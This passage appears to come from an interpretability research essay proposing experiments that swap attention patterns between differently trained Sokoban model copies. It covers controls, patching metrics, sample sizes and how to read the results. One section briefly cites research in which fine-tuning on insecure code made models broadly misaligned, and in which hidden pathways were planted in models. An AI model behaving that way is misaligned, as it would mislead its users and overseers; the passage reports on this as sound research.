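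Both calculations are correct. The varied-prompt copy has later layers that can turn the new names into an answer, so good attention is worth 27 points there. The fixed-prompt copy mostly lacks such layers, so the same attention is worth only 12. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the difference an interaction:

Y(V, V) − Y(F, V) − Y(V, F) + Y(F, F) = 70 − 22 − 43 + 10 = 15.

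The total effect is the sum of the indirect effect (12), the direct effect (33) and the interaction (15). The interaction's 15 points require both the new attention and the other changes from training, so crediting them to either alone would be arbitrary. Researchers should report both swaps.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares this situation to an AND gate, which needs both of its inputs. If both are broken, repairing one does not restore the gate, but breaking one input of a working gate stops it. An OR gate needs only one input, so repairing one is enough to restore it and breaking one does no harm. If the varied-prompt copy had a second route from the instruction to the answer, the reverse swap might therefore do little harm even though the forward swap helped a lot. Bruijns and colleagues saw something similar in their copying models,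 where restoring the keys and values of an attention layer that a task did not need still brought the task back to full accuracy.

The two directions can differ greatly in practice. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined a GPT-2 head that helps the model choose between two people's names. Restoring this head in a run with a corrupted prompt raised the model's preference for the right name by 2.58, but corrupting it in a normal run lowered the preference by only 0.29. They prove that the interaction is limited by how much the head's output changes, how much the rest of the model changes and how nonlinear the later layers are. Vig and colleagues changed one pronoun, so their interactions were small, but two copies with different training could differ far more.

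### Checking that the swap works

A failed swap might mean that attention is unimportant, or that the method cannot transfer anything between these two models. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) shows that the result can depend heavily on what is copied. Copying one set of coordinates from a fine-tuned model into its base model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, but copying along the directions in which the two models differed most raised it to 73.0%. The proposed experiment should therefore include a swap of complete internal vectors at one layer. If that swap restores most of the accuracy and the attention swap does not, the failure is evidence that attention is unimportant.

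An even stricter check is to train a few extra pairs, fine-tuning only the query and key matrices. The copies in each pair then differ only in how they compute attention weights, so swapping every pattern must reproduce the other copy's answers, apart from rounding. Any other result points to a programming error.

### Controls

| Control | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Many random seeds per condition | Mistaking chance differences between training runs for an effect of the prompts |
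| Comparison at equal ID accuracy | Mistaking a difference in how much the copies have learned for a difference in robustness |
| Random heads changed by the same amount | Crediting particular heads with an effect that any disturbance would produce |
| Value vectors held fixed | Counting a change in what tokens pass on as a change in attention |
| Swaps on ID as well as OOD prompts | Missing an effect that appears only on new prompts, or overlooking general damage |
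| Predictions registered in advance | Picking the heads, layers or measures that happen to give the hoped-for result |

Matching the models' in-distribution (ID) accuracy will take some effort, because Qwen did somewhat worse on familiar puzzles after training on varied prompts. Researchers would have to save checkpoints throughout training and compare those with equal ID accuracy, which also guards against comparing models at different stages of training.

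The swap must be limited to selected heads, because swapping every head would leave none for the random-head control. Researchers could use separate pairs of copies to choose the heads whose instruction attention differs most between the conditions, then keep that list fixed. If the swap moves 30% of a chosen head's attention to other tokens, the control should move 30% in a random head from the same layer. Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) took similar precautions when they edited model weights in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*. They chose the layers before testing any behaviour and compared their edits with random edits of the same size.

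*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) adds a useful control in which the patched values come from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens. For Sokoban, the attention patterns would come from running the varied-prompt copy on a prompt with the same layout but different move names. If this restored accuracy just as well, the benefit would come from a general tendency to attend to those positions, not from a response to the particular names, though attention could still be its cause.

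That study copied the whole output of each head, but the proposed experiment must copy only the attention weights, so that the receiving model computes its own value vectors. The value vectors in later layers will still change because the swap changes their inputs, and this is part of attention's indirect effect. A stricter version would freeze every value vector as it was before the swap. Any accuracy that remains does not depend on passing information through later heads' values.

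The swaps on familiar prompts help to show whether swapping itself damages the model. If the forward swap cut accuracy on these prompts from 98% to 60%, the imported patterns would clearly not suit the receiving model. A small gain on new prompts might then understate how much those patterns could help a model that had adapted to them.

### Scoring the answers

Copying attention patterns between runs is a form of activation patching, so published guidance on patching applies to it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and of corrupted input can change the conclusions. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using several metrics, including at least one continuous one. Accuracy can miss a contribution that is too small to change the answer. Probability is continuous, but adding 2 to a token's score before the final softmax can raise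 the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability.

They prefer the difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers, here the new and old names of the correct move. This measure can mislead when a model has memorised the old names, because the model strongly favours "up", so almost any damage will lower the score of "up" and make the difference look better. The researchers should therefore check each score separately and keep accuracy as the main outcome. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) similarly argues that a shift in probabilities without a change in the preferred answer does not show that a patch has transferred a computation.

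*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that common interventions often push a model's internal vectors outside their natural range. To test whether this matters, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt but could produce the expected answer when an intervention activated them. On a pronoun task, two standard measures of how unnatural the patched vector looked were worse than guessing at identifying these false successes, with AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46.

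They instead forced later neurons back into their range in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the preference for that answer remained. This identified false successes with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but was much less reliable when only the combination of their values was unusual. The check would suit the reverse swap better than the forward one, because a fixed-prompt copy rarely gives the new names unaided, which leaves few normal runs for comparison.

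The danger seems limited. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. The planted pathways were mainly a problem for methods that search for an intervention that works, and an attention swap involves no such search.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with ablation, control interventions and new families of prompts. New families are especially important here because a patching result applies only to the kinds of prompt the researchers tested. For example, a swap that works when moves are renamed as letters may fail when the rules of the puzzle change.

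### Why a regression is not enough

A much easier method would be to measure attention and accuracy, then use a regression to estimate how much of the effect passes through attention. Shihab and colleagues did this after removing the strongest directions from some of a model's weight matrices. On 400 examples, attention to task-relevant tokens fell by 18 percentage points, and the rate at which the model assigned values to the wrong variable rose by 21 points. When they added two attention measures to the regression, the estimated direct effect of the edit shrank by 46%.

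Shihab and colleagues call the 46% figure descriptive because they randomised neither attention measure, so it does not establish that 46% of the damage passed through attention. The edit may have caused errors by damaging something else while also making attention less focused on the same examples. The regression would then attribute damage to attention that attention did not cause. The study shows that edits can do damage by other routes. Editing only the value and output matrices lowered one model's score on school mathematics problems by 14.7 points, and editing only its MLPs lowered it by 17.2.

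A regression over the Sokoban copies would have the same weakness. Researchers can assign the training prompts at random, but each copy's attention still develops along with everything else it learns. The swap avoids this by setting the attention directly while keeping the model's parameters the same.

### A fixed phrase that can pass for generalisation

Test accuracy could also overstate robustness if the test prompts share a phrase with all the training prompts. Suppose every training and test prompt in both conditions begins with "You are a puzzle assistant". The varied-prompt copies might have learned to follow new move names only after that phrase. Their 70% accuracy would look like general robustness, but accuracy might be much closer to 10% for a user who left the phrase out.

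*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) uses "conditionalization" to mean that a model shows a learned behaviour mainly when some feature of its training prompts is present. The paper studies inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model won't show it unless asked. It found that training with a fixed prompt, even an irrelevant one, could keep a learned behaviour from appearing under other prompts. In one experiment, models trained to write insecure code were less broadly misaligned when tested with a different neutral system prompt from the one used in training. Some apparent successes of inoculation may therefore be due to the change of prompt itself.

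For the Sokoban models, researchers should run each test with the phrase present, reworded and absent. If accuracy drops from 70% to 25% when they reword it, most of the apparent robustness depends on the phrase. They should also exclude the phrase from the instruction attention score, because a head may attend to a familiar opening without attending to the new move names.

A prompt may still cue a suppressed behaviour after the words used in training are removed. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, the behaviour is more likely to return when a prompt produces internal states like those from training, and similar wording only partly predicts this. The new test prompts should therefore differ from the training prompts in more than one phrase.

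### How many models to train

The experiment can also test whether instruction attention predicts robustness among copies with the same kind of training. The number of copies needed to detect a correlation r is

n = ((z₁ + z₂) / arctanh r)² + 3,

where z₁ = 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and z₂ = 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. For r = 0.3, this gives (2.80 / 0.31)² + 3, or about 85 models, the same figure as the *Correlation Test Sample Size Calculator* reports. A correlation of 0.5 would need only about 30, but one of 0.2 would need 194.

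Pooling both conditions without adjustment would be a mistake, because varied prompts may raise attention and accuracy together. That would produce a strong correlation even if attention and accuracy were unrelated within each condition. If the researchers assume that the relationship is the same in both conditions, they can subtract each condition's average before pooling. This adjustment requires one extra model, for a total of 86, or 43 pairs. At eight hours per run, one machine would finish the training in about 29 days.

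The swaps need fewer copies because each copy is its own control. If the forward swap adds 12 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points across pairs, about 15 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Showing that the effect is larger than that of changing random heads would take more pairs.

### What the results would mean

Before running the swaps, the researchers should decide what counts as a large effect, for example a third of the total.

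| Forward swap | Reverse swap | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Large gain | Large loss | Attention causes much of the robustness, and changing it alone can repair a brittle model |
| Small gain | Large loss | Robust models need their attention patterns, but those patterns are of little use without other changes from training |
| Large gain | Small loss | Better attention is one route to robustness, and robust models also have another |
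| Small gain | Small loss | Attention is mostly a by-product of training on varied prompts |

These interpretations assume that swapping complete internal vectors works and that random changes have much less effect. If random changes help just as much, the gain comes from disrupting the model's tendency to give the old names.

If the forward gain was small, the firm with forty email sorters would have a reason not to train copies for high attention to instructions, whatever the reverse swap showed. If the forward gain was large and the reverse loss small, the firm would have little reason to reject a copy for low attention, since the copy might be using the other route.

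The most likely result for Sokoban seems to be a small gain and a large loss, because the later layers of the fixed-prompt copies have probably not learned to use new names. A large forward gain would be more surprising and more useful, because it would mean that training on one prompt had left those layers able to follow new instructions and had mainly changed their inputs.
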